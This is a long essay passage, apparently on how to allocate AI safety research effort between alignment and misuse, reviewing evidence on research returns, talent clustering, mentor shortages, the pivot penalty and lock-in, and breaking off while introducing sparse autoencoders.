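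Rapid growth can also make an area look as if it has increasing returns when it doesn't. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising educational attainment, better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of effort going into research. Most of these sources of growth cannot keep rising forever. Similarly, if alignment research has sped up while its staff and computing power were multiplying, the extra effort may fully explain the speedup. Testing this requires estimating λ and φ separately, which takes long-run data on both effort and results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey methods for this, from naive calculations to Bayesian inference, and apply them to cases ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software.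 Software research is probably the closest of these cases to AI safety, though its progress is much easier to measure.

### Larger grants and larger fields

Some studies look at individual researchers instead of industries. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) matched 8.1 billion dollars in grants held by 12,720 Québec researchers from 1998 to 2012 with the articles those researchers published from 2000 to 2013. In both the social sciences and health, about 20 percent of researchers had 80 percent of the money. Mongeon and colleagues estimated how a researcher's number of articles, average citations relative to others in the same speciality, and number of articles among the most cited tenth varied with annual funding.

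In the full sample, all the coefficients were far below 1, the value at which output would rise in proportion to funding. The highest was 0.321, for articles in natural sciences and engineering, so researchers with twice the funding published about 25 percent more. The lowest was 0.079, for highly cited articles in the social sciences, or about 6 percent more for twice the funding. The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering averaged 40 times as much funding as the others in their field and published 5 times as many articles.

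The estimates are less reliable than they appear because they depend heavily on outliers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed statistical outliers, the coefficient for articles in natural sciences and engineering rose from 0.321 to 0.924, which is nearly proportional. The coefficient for highly cited articles rose to 1.22, so twice the funding was associated with 2.3 times as many of them. About a fifth of the researchers had no grants, and zero has no logarithm, which may be one reason a regression on the logarithm of funding gives such sensitive results. Even without the outliers, though, the fitted curves still mostly flattened. In health and the social sciences they usually bent at around 50,000 Canadian dollars a year, and in natural sciences and engineering they turned down at around 300,000.

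Mongeon and colleagues recommend smaller grants for more people, but say they cannot infer what causes the pattern. Many of the best-funded researchers they looked up were older people with administrative duties, including deans and heads of department. Grants may partly be a reward for past work, and an applicant's name on a grant doesn't prove that the applicant spent it. The study also excludes grants for equipment and buildings, which a separate body usually pays for in Canada. Its evidence is therefore mainly about running costs, and leaves out the fixed costs that most clearly produce increasing returns.

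Other studies they review give mixed results. Among 720 American bioscientists, a 10 percent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 percent more articles. A study of whole universities found that the number of articles rose in proportion to spending. German research on outside funding found that efficiency rose with the first sums and fell beyond a threshold, which makes the output curve S-shaped. It seems quite possible that returns diminish for each professor but stay constant for the university, because a university can spend more by hiring more professors.

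A safety funder can expand in the same way, by giving small grants to 200 people who all work on alignment. This spreads money in the sense that Mongeon and colleagues recommend, but it also concentrates effort on one route. Their study is evidence against giving most of the budget to a few star researchers, but it provides very little evidence about whether all 200 should work on the same danger.

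In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers in 241 fields to see what happens to new work as a field publishes more each year. In large fields, new papers are less likely to join the most-cited ones, and the list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year. Chu and Evans suggest that people with too many papers to read fall back on the well-known ones, so new ideas get less of the attention they would need to displace old ones.

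Some scientists find this argument persuasive. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years of experience writes that most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as they did fifty years ago, and that today's papers are harder to follow. On this account, extra investment in a large field produces a less than proportional increase in progress and makes the accepted view harder to challenge.

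Chu and Evans admit that time may explain the pattern. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may have a settled list of classics whatever its size. Separating the effects of age and size would require comparing fields that reached the same size at very different ages. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. A stable list of classics could mean that newcomers cannot get attention for their work, or that the classics are right and people are applying them.

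The largest fields in this sample publish tens of thousands of papers a year. If the effect is real, alignment could suffer from it as the field grows, particularly once AI systems write many of the papers, but it is weaker evidence about what the next hundred researchers would achieve now. Researchers in a crowded alignment field with a fixed canon would also find it harder to notice that they were working on the wrong problem, which adds to the risk of lock-in.

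### The case for logarithmic returns

People who advise donors and job-seekers often need to estimate how returns change with effort in areas where nobody has measured this. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, usually assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives the most explicit argument for logarithmic returns. Its premises are that an area contains many separate problems, their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not on average more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Suppose ten problems take about 1 unit of effort each, ten take about 10, and ten take about 100. If people start with the easiest, the first ten take 10 units in all, the next ten take 100, and the last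 ten take 1,000. Each group brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

The result holds even if people don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considers a planner who knows everything and takes the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost first, and one who knows nothing and works on all of them at once. Both get roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range, although the ignorant planner's returns fall more slowly. In one simulation with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the value of further effort fell by a factor of 1.4 when total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, compared with a factor of 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

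The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the problems are separate. Solving one never makes another easier, so the model includes the fishing-out effect from Jones's equation but not the standing-on-shoulders effect. Alignment research probably doesn't fit this assumption well. A reliable way to detect deception in an AI model, for instance, would help people judge many other safety techniques. The more problems an area has whose solutions help with others, the longer its returns could keep increasing before the hard problems dominate.

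A companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), compares the prediction with data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. The data support the prediction reasonably well, but they mostly describe large, established activities, where diminishing returns are least controversial.

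Returns can diminish less steeply than a logarithm. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* discusses a broader family of curves, in which the value of the next unit of effort is proportional to existing effort raised to the power −η. When η is 1 the curve is logarithmic, and when η is 0 returns are constant. The funder Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that value, the next unit of effort does only about 2.4 times as much good in an area a tenth the size of another, compared with ten times under the logarithmic assumption. A modest advantage for alignment, such as a higher chance of catastrophe from misalignment, could then outweigh the greater neglect of other areas.

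According to *Diminishing returns*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, Michael Dickens argued in 2016 that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) had no detectable diminishing returns. If so, the neglectedness of an area gives no reason to prefer it, and people should work wherever the danger and the chance of reducing it are greatest. But the lack of a detectable decline is weak evidence for concentrating effort, because returns could diminish undetected in a small field with very noisy results. Dickens's claim also doesn't establish that returns increase.

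Both 80,000 Hours and Cotton-Barratt concede that the logarithmic rule may not hold in very small areas. Cotton-Barratt expects it to be least accurate at the beginning and end of a field. It has to fail at the beginning because it would give the first few hours of work enormous value, but even the easiest problem takes some minimum effort to solve.

The logarithmic rule can fail badly for a vaccine against a new disease. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 million to 2 million dollars would have been worth as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, but no vaccine programme could have reached billions of people for 2 million dollars. Early money can be valuable because it attracts later money, but this is a weak defence of the rule for COVID-19, since governments were going to spend vastly more whatever the first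 donors did. It is a stronger defence for AI safety, where the first researchers could not count on anybody following them, and part of what they achieved was to persuade others that the problem was real.

Few people now doubt that the earliest alignment work had increasing returns of some kind. The disagreement is about how far the steep part of the curve extends, and the evidence on economies, industries, individual scientists and very large fields doesn't show where it ends. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* notes that research on the size and structure of funding has mostly concerned individual scientists, and that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear. To find out where alignment stands, a funder would have to compare what groups of different sizes achieved on similar alignment problems over several years, and do the same for misuse. Without that comparison,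 the belief that alignment is still on the steep part rests mostly on the judgement of people who work in it, who can more easily see which problems extra colleagues would help them solve than how much work those colleagues would duplicate.

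## Talent clustering

Duplicated work reduces what each additional researcher adds, but colleagues can also make one another more productive. If this gain outweighs the duplication, output per person rises as a group grows, and a funder gets more research from one group of 200 than from two groups of 100.

Colleagues could help each other by sharing unpublished results, including failures, so others don't spend months repeating them. A large group can match people to projects better, because someone who turns out to be good at proofs and poor at experiments can switch projects without looking for a new job. Newcomers learn from senior people how to pick a problem and when to drop it, which is hard to learn from papers. A large group is also more likely to include a reviewer who can find the flaw in an argument within a week.

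These gains have limits. Doubling a group roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations (ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190), but each person still has the same number of hours for talking.

### A shared city or a shared subject

Researchers can cluster in one place, as software engineers have in San Francisco, or on one topic, as mathematicians on different continents do when they work on the same conjecture. Only clustering on a topic gives a reason to favour work on one route to catastrophe, though people often confuse the two. One city, or even one building, can house people who work on misalignment, pathogens and the law of emergency powers, so if the benefits come mostly from being near other capable people, a funder can get them while still balancing its support across routes.

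The best-known estimate of the benefits of clustering combines the effects of place and topic. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors in the United States and defined a cluster as everyone who files patents in the same city and research field. The study covered 179 cities but only five fields, and nearly all technical work on AI safety would fall into one of them, computer science. So even if the estimate is right, it supports bringing safety researchers to the same city much more than it supports having them all work on the same problem.

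### Moretti's estimate

Moretti studied the top tenth of inventors by number of patents, using filings from 1971 to 2007. The main analysis compared each inventor's output in years when the surrounding cluster was larger or smaller. The elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size was 0.0676, so an inventor produced about 0.65 percent more patents a year in a cluster 10 percent larger, and nearly 5 percent more in a cluster twice the size.

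That is a modest gain for one person, but clusters differ greatly in size. Moretti calculated that if inventors in each field were spread evenly across American cities, the country would produce about 11 percent fewer patents.

Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors until digital photography destroyed its main business. The city's cluster shrank by about half relative to other cities between 1996 and 2007. Over the same period, inventors who worked outside both Kodak and photography became about 20 percent less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. The main estimate implies a fall of less than 5 percent. Either losing a cluster lowers productivity more than gaining one raises it, or something else also hurt Rochester's inventors, such as the city's general decline after it lost its largest employer.

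Other economists relied on the result. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, for example, cites Moretti for the claim that large clusters make inventors more productive rather than just attracting productive ones. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, used Moretti's paper as its main evidence on technology clusters when deciding how to fund housing policy work. It hired Michael Wiebe to extend the paper slightly, but he found ten problems with it. In 2026, the journal that had published Moretti's paper published Wiebe's comment on it under the same title.

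### Wiebe's corrections

Two of the ten problems are serious, because they affect the tests that were meant to show cause and effect.

Inventors may move to large clusters because their careers are already going well, which would make the clusters look more productive than they are. Moretti checked for this with an event study, which tracks inventors' output before and after they move to another city. If clusters matter, output should change after the move, and it should change more when someone moves from a tiny cluster to a huge one than between two of similar size. If output was already rising before the move, talent or ambition is the likelier explanation. Moretti reported that output rose after the move and found no sign of a rise before it.

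But the model behind that result used the size of the cluster in each year rather than the change that came from moving, so it also included changes from other people coming and going. When Wiebe instead traced how output varied with the change in average cluster size from the five years before the move to the five years after it, the effect disappeared.

The other test deals with local causes that affect both the size of a cluster and its members' output. A subsidy for chip makers, for example, might bring inventors to a city and also help those already there file more patents, even if the inventors never speak to each other. Economists try to address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes the size of the cluster but has no other connection with its members' output. Moretti used firms that have laboratories in several cities. If a firm with a laboratory in Seattle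 hires more inventors in Boston and Austin, it is probably expanding in Seattle too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Seattle. Subsidies in Seattle should therefore not influence the part of its cluster's growth that can be predicted from hiring elsewhere.

Building this measure requires subtracting each city's number for last year from its number for this year. Moretti's code did not sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's number from another's. When Wiebe did the subtraction within each city, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

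Neither null result proves that clusters have no effect. The original correlation remains, with an elasticity of 0.0588 in Wiebe's version of the data, and the effect is small enough that noisy data could hide it. Wiebe adds that some of the recorded moves may be false, which would make a real effect look weaker. The code gave a Paul H. Hamisch Jr. and a Paul H. Hamisch Sr. the same identity, and if two such people lived in different cities, they would look like one person who kept moving. A false move has no effect, so if half the recorded moves were false, a real effect would look roughly half its size.

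Wiebe also corrected Moretti's finding that patent quality, measured by citations from later patents, rises with cluster size. Many patents have no citations, and zero has no logarithm, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to each count. On the resulting scale, going from no citations to one counts for about 17 times as much as going from one to two. Wiebe used a method that treats each extra citation alike, fixed an error in the adjustment for co-inventors, and found that citations per patent fall by about 5 percent when a cluster doubles in size. Wiebe suggests that firms in large clusters may file weak patents to use in lawsuits. When Wiebe weighted patents by their citations, the association between output and cluster size shrank by about a third but remained positive. Judging an AI safety hub by its number of papers could likewise miss differences in quality.

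Wiebe also found that the association varies far more than Moretti reported. The elasticity is about 0.14 in the largest quarter of clusters and 0.02 in the smallest. It is slightly negative for the 90 percent of inventors with the fewest patents, which suggests that large clusters crowd some of them out. If the association is causal, clustering matters even more for the country's output than Moretti thought, but the gains go mainly to star inventors in clusters that are already big. That doesn't fit well with the idea that a small field such as alignment gains the most from clustering while it is small.

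Moretti does not seem to have replied publicly. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe writes that Moretti never answered a July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback. The American Economic Review (2026) published the comment in its July issue without a reply.

More recent evidence does point to a local effect. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used differences in state income tax, which lead some top inventors to move for reasons unrelated to research at their destination. One additional top inventor raised patenting in the surrounding area by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent among local inventors who had a different employer and had never worked with the newcomer, so some knowledge seems to spread beyond the newcomer's collaborators and coworkers.

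This is probably the best current evidence that place matters, but it is hard to apply to a large hub. The average area received a top inventor about once every two and a half years. The area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, received about 22 a year, and each arrival there is unlikely to have added 6 percent. Murata and Nakajima also measure the total number of patents local inventors file, so part of the gain could come from more people filing patents rather than each person filing more.

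### When scientists lose their colleagues

Some economists have instead studied researchers who suddenly lost colleagues. These losses are useful evidence because the remaining researchers did not choose them.

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars, and within two years it had removed 13 to 18 percent of the people in these subjects. Many of those dismissed were among the best in the world, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many members and others lost none, and most of the posts stayed empty for years. If good colleagues in the same department make a scientist more productive, those who remained in the worst-hit departments should have published less than those in departments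 that lost nobody.

Waldinger found that losing local colleagues had no effect on scientists' productivity, even when the colleagues shared their speciality, as when theoretical physicists lost other theoretical physicists. But losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a scientist's productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Many of these coauthors worked at other universities and collaborated by post. Productivity fell only for scientists who had written something with the lost coauthor in the previous four years.

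Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department's faculty mattered a great deal for its PhD students' later careers, though not for its professors' output. The paper's explanation is that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university. If so, a hub is most valuable to people entering a field, and an established researcher can get much of the same benefit from a few good collaborators elsewhere.

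Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the sudden deaths of 112 leading life scientists at American medical schools. They compared 5,064 of the scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had lived. After the death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Most of them had not written anything with the dead scientist for years, so the loss of a partner on a current project can't explain all of the decline.

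The drop was considerably larger for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but no larger for coauthors at the same institution than for those far away. This supports clustering by topic over clustering by place, although Azoulay and colleagues warn that a university may have compensated its own staff after a death, which would hide a local effect. The sample also leaves out people who had never written with the star, so it cannot show how the star affected the rest of the field.

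*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the narrow subfields in which 452 eminent scientists were active when they died. After the deaths, the number of papers by the scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 percent, offsetting the whole decline within five years. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

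Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they did not want to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or had influence over grants and journals. The same scientist could therefore raise close colleagues' output while keeping out people with better ideas. A funder who measured only those colleagues' output would overestimate the cluster's value to the field.

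Leading scientists can also enlarge a field by attracting new researchers to it. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who had fled Germany. The increase came from new researchers, not from higher output by those already there. For AI safety, the value of this effect depends on where the recruits come from. Safety as a whole gains if a well-known alignment researcher attracts people from advertising technology, but if the recruits would otherwise have worked on preventing misuse, their loss to that area offsets part of the gain in alignment.

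### The shortage of mentors

There is much less evidence on AI safety itself, and most of it concerns mentoring. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that places newcomers with established safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and more money doesn't quickly change that.

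Organisations respond by hiring very selectively and looking for people who can work with little supervision from the start. Because a bad hire takes up so much scarce attention, they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Hubs therefore help people get hired, apart from any exchange of ideas, because people there can work alongside researchers whose recommendations are trusted. This way of hiring also makes the field harder to enter from outside, and the evidence from subfields whose leading scientists died suggests that this may keep out some of the best ideas.

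MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also trains people for these jobs and asks for donations, so it has an interest in concluding that training matters. Its account does vary between organisations, though, and some large ones had senior people with time to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

A shortage of mentors causes sharply diminishing returns at first. Suppose an area has eight senior researchers. Three spend all their time hiring, reviewing and raising money, and the other five can supervise four newcomers each. The first 20 newcomers are productive, but the next one has no supervisor and will either achieve little or take attention away from the others. A donor who pays for 20 more at that point gets very little.

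A research area can have increasing returns over several years. Suppose an area has eight senior researchers. Three are needed to run it, and the other five each supervise four newcomers. Every three years, one newcomer in four becomes a senior researcher and one senior researcher in four leaves. After three years the area has gained five seniors and lost two, so it has 11. Eight of them are free to supervise 32 newcomers, and three years later the area has about 16 seniors. If the original eight were instead split equally between two areas that each need three people to run, each area would have one senior free to supervise. Each would train four newcomers, gain one senior and lose one every three years. After six years the two areas together would still have eight seniors, about half as many as the single area.

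One large area grows faster than two small ones because running an area takes a fixed amount of senior time whatever its size, and training compounds that advantage. If running an area took no time, two areas of four seniors would grow exactly as fast as one area of eight. They would also grow as fast if the same three people handled hiring, reviewing and fundraising for both, since five seniors would then be free in total, as in the single area. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI can spread some of this overhead over many teams, whatever route each team works on, though nobody seems to have published a comparison of researchers' output inside and outside such offices.

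Mentoring is harder to share between areas. An interpretability researcher can teach someone how to design an experiment, but not how a bill gets through Congress. According to MATS, candidates for governance jobs most often lack direct experience of government, which they can get only by working in it. Putting safety measures into commercial models is similarly hard to learn outside the companies that build them. Moving an experienced lawyer to alignment would therefore do little to relieve its shortage of mentors. Newcomers who have not specialised yet give up much less by moving, so for the next few years it seems best to send them wherever a competent supervisor has time for them, even if that is not the area a funder thinks most important.

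The long-run gains also take time. In the example, the first new mentors appear after three years, which is too late to help if dangerous systems arrive in two. AI may also disrupt the cycle. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors accept. They also said that organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves its mentors' time now but trains fewer future mentors. The shortage could ease instead if AI systems take over much of the supervision, but in late 2025 the interviewees mostly described a higher bar for newcomers.

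## Momentum, switching costs and lock-in

Experienced researchers who change subject leave behind code, collaborators and a sense of which ideas have already failed, and rebuilding these takes time. People who favour concentrating on alignment sometimes call this momentum, and argue that because the field has got going, it should keep going. The word covers two effects. Past work can make the next step more productive, as when a laboratory reuses software it wrote last year. It can also mean that researchers lose more by leaving, because what they have learned is less useful elsewhere.

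Momentum and switching costs both keep a team where it is, but only momentum makes staying more valuable. Suppose a team produces 10 units of progress a year with its current approach. A rival approach would yield 15 a year, after two years of retraining that yield nothing. Over ten years, switching yields 120 units and staying yields 100, so the team should switch. If past work raises the team's output on its current approach to 13 a year, staying yields 130, so the team should stay. Now suppose output is still 10, but the team has specialised so narrowly that retraining would take four years. Switching then yields only 90, so the team should stay, but its past work has not raised its output and has reduced the most it can produce over the ten years from 120 units to 100.

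The second effect can also keep a team on a bad approach. If retraining took six years, switching would yield 60 units, and the team would stay even if its current approach produced only 7 units a year. So researchers remaining in alignment is no evidence that returns there are increasing. Supporters of concentration need evidence of the first effect, which the exponent φ describes in the equation for new ideas.

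If a team produces nothing during two years of retraining, switching to an approach that yields 15 units a year instead of 10 increases its total output only if it has more than six years left. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years should therefore be willing to stay with a worse approach than someone who expects them in twenty.

### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measures what researchers lose by moving to a new research area. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

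To measure how far a paper lies from its author's earlier work, Hill and colleagues counted how often it cites each journal. They did the same for everything the author had written in the previous three years, which gives two lists of numbers, r for the new paper and R for the earlier ones. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

pivot = 1 − (r · R) / (‖r‖ ‖R‖)

A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work scores 0, and one that cites only journals new to the author scores 1. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and a new paper cites B and C equally, the paper scores 0.5. The median paper in 2020 scored 0.60, so the measure picks up fairly ordinary changes of topic. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology categories instead of journals.

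Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the top 5 percent by citations in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4 percent of the time, and those with the largest 2.2 percent. For patents the figures were 8.0 and 3.8 percent. Some of this gap could arise because weaker researchers make larger pivots, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's lowest-pivot work was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be a hit than the rest of their work, and their highest-pivot work was 1.8 points less likely. For someone whose papers are hits 5 percent of the time, that means a hit rate of roughly 7 percent for their lowest-pivot work and 3 percent for their highest-pivot work.

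The penalty appeared in 93 percent of the 154 scientific fields, and in 88 percent of them it grew over time. Hill and colleagues think specialisation is the most likely reason. As knowledge deepens, each person masters a narrower part of it and has more to learn before reaching the frontier of another area. High-pivot papers tended to combine earlier work in unusual ways, but they lacked the grounding in conventional combinations that successful papers usually have.

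Reputation explains some of the penalty but apparently not most of it. Among papers by the same person in the same journal, which had much the same readers, the penalty was only about 28 percent less steep. It also appeared among investors, who don't care about academic standing. Stock prices implied that the highest-pivot patents were worth 29 percent less than the lowest-pivot ones.

Hill and colleagues found that high-pivot papers were even scarcer among the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent, so outsiders did not make up for more frequent failures with occasional extraordinary work. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Azoulay and colleagues, in which outsiders wrote many highly cited papers after a leading scientist in the subfield died. Perhaps those outsiders already had good ideas and were waiting for an obstacle to disappear, whereas Hill and colleagues counted everyone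 who moved, for whatever reason.

#### Retractions and COVID-19

People may also change subject because their work is going badly, so poor work could be the cause of moving and not the result. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that had little to do with their own ability. After the retraction, their average pivot rose by 2.5 percentage points and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points, relative to similar researchers.

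The decline is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is larger than the theory can explain. If a move across the whole scale lowers a researcher's result by about 4 points, a move of 2.5 percent of the scale should lower it by about 0.1. Most of the decline probably has another cause, such as the loss of a finding that the researchers were still relying on. The retractions are stronger evidence that researchers suffer when their line of work collapses than that they suffer from changing subject.

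COVID-19 showed how researchers fare when they move to a topic in high demand. Almost nobody had studied coronaviruses before 2020, yet by May of that year 4.5 percent of all new scientific papers concerned the disease. Their authors had moved far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82. Citations take years to accumulate, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by how often its journal had published hits in the past. COVID-19 papers did better than others on average because demand for them was high, but those by researchers whose earlier work was distant from the topic did much worse than those by researchers whose earlier work was close to it. The 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with pivots at or below the median.

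Scientists tried to compensate with larger teams and new coauthors. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and more of those authors were working together for the first time. Both changes were associated with better results, but the penalty remained, whether or not a paper had grant funding.

#### What citations leave out

Citations may understate the value of moving. In the Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought that the study had under-explored the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. Hill and colleagues checked several periods for counting citations and found much the same pattern, but this check doesn't address the three-year window used to measure pivots. If a physicist moves into biology, struggles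 for three years and then writes an excellent paper, the weak early papers count as large pivots and the excellent one as a small pivot. The study therefore captures the early penalty for moving but leaves out most of the later benefit. Hill and colleagues suggest studying these longer shifts in future work.

Citations also depend on how many researchers can use a paper, and a neglected area has few. Journal rank was an even worse measure of a paper's value during the pandemic, when one competent trial of a treatment could matter more than a hundred papers in high-ranking journals. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Nature's editorial on the study called for more encouragement of researchers who change fields.

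By a rough calculation, if moving to a new area cuts a researcher's hit rate from 7 percent to 3 percent, the move breaks even when a hit there is worth about 2.3 times as much. The value of a hit could easily differ by more than that between two routes to catastrophe, in either direction. The lower hit rate therefore rules out moves between areas of similar value, but a researcher who has seriously misjudged which danger matters most would still do better to move.

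Changing discipline at the start of a career seems to reduce the chance of PhD admission only slightly. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applicants to PhD programmes outside their previous discipline. After adjustment for grades and demographic characteristics, the average change of discipline lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. However, Hill and colleagues found a penalty for switching in researchers' output even very early in their careers.

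### Moving people later

Switching costs are a reason for each researcher to specialise. Someone who spends ten years on alignment will usually achieve more than someone who spends two years on each of five problems. But switching costs are also a reason not to leave a line of research unstaffed until the danger becomes clear. Hill and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for science policy. Because a research portfolio changes more slowly than a financial one, they recommend investing in a varied set of scientists beforehand. They also suggest that organisations entering a new area hire people who already know it, which is possible only if somebody has trained them.

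The size of reserve worth keeping depends on what the reserve does. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all working on alignment, and after five years they discover that misuse needs the work of 40 fully effective people for two years. If newcomers to misuse are half as effective, 80 researchers have to move. Had ten people worked on misuse from the start, 60 others would have had to join them, for a total of 70. Needing ten fewer people for two years saves 20 researcher-years. But keeping ten people on misuse for the first five years would have taken 50 researcher-years from alignment, so purely as insurance, the reserve takes more researcher-years than it saves.

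The reserve saves more if its ten members can teach. If their help lets newcomers work at three-quarters strength, only 40 people have to join them. That is 30 fewer people working on misuse than if nobody had prepared, which saves 60 researcher-years. Even this saving exceeds the researcher-years the reserve uses only if the emergency is quite likely. Counting the reserve's ordinary work during the five quiet years would make it worthwhile, since research on misuse is useful before any emergency.

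Deadlines affect this calculation most. If people need a year to become useful and the danger arrives in six months, moving all 100 people achieves nothing, while the ten already there can do something. A route where warning may come late therefore needs some permanent staff, and people who can teach are worth more there than the same number of beginners.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The pivot penalty applies to researchers who have already chosen an area. A field can also get stuck because newcomers, who face no such penalty, keep choosing what their predecessors chose. The economist W. Brian Arthur described how this happens in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

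In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful with every adoption, because earlier users improve it or make it easier to learn. Everyone picks whichever technology is better for them at the time, without looking ahead.

Suppose that before anyone has adopted either technology, the first kind of person gets 10 units of value from A and 8 from B, while the second kind gets 8 from A and 12 from B. Each adoption then adds half a unit to that technology's value for everyone.

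1. At first all follow their own taste, so the lead of one technology over the other goes up and down like a running count of coin tosses.
2. If A gets nine adoptions ahead, its extra 4.5 units outweigh the 4 units by which the second kind prefers B. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow.
3. If B gets five adoptions ahead, the same happens to the first kind, who prefer A by only 2 units, and everybody chooses B.

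One of these leads must eventually occur, so one technology always takes over, and the order in which people arrive decides which. B is the better technology, since its average value across both kinds of people is 10 units, compared with 9 for A, and both gain equally from adoption. Yet A still takes over in 5 cases out of 14, about 36 percent, by getting nine ahead before B gets five ahead.

Larger losses are possible if the better technology starts slowly. Suppose everyone has the same taste, and technology A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each previous adoption, while B is worth 5 plus 0.3. Chance plays no part here, because everyone chooses A, which is worth more to each person when they choose. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20 units, but B would have been worth 35 after the same number.

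Arthur's lock-in result depends on returns that keep increasing. If adopting a technology doesn't make it any better for later adopters, everyone follows their own taste and the two technologies share the market about equally. If crowding makes a popular technology worse, newcomers choose the other one. Arthur thought that light-water reactors, which came to dominate American nuclear power, might be a case of lock-in, because the US Navy had backed them early for its submarines.

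The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later doubted that serious lock-in is common. They argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can profit by organising the move to it. This argument is weaker for safety research, where hardly anyone can charge for a method. But a large laboratory or funder can organise the move by funding the first users of a neglected method until it has its own tools and literature. Doing this early costs less, because the funding needed grows with the established method's lead.

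Someone who adopts a popular research method finds software, tutorials, reviewers who understand it and employers who want it. These make the method more rewarding to use, whether or not researchers learn anything true about AI from it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the interpretability field recently adopted one method and then partly left it. Neural networks consist of many simple units called neurons, each of which becomes active on some inputs. In an early image-recognition model, researchers found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The best-known responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

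A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to undo the folding. If x is the list of numbers describing a model's activity at one point, the autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

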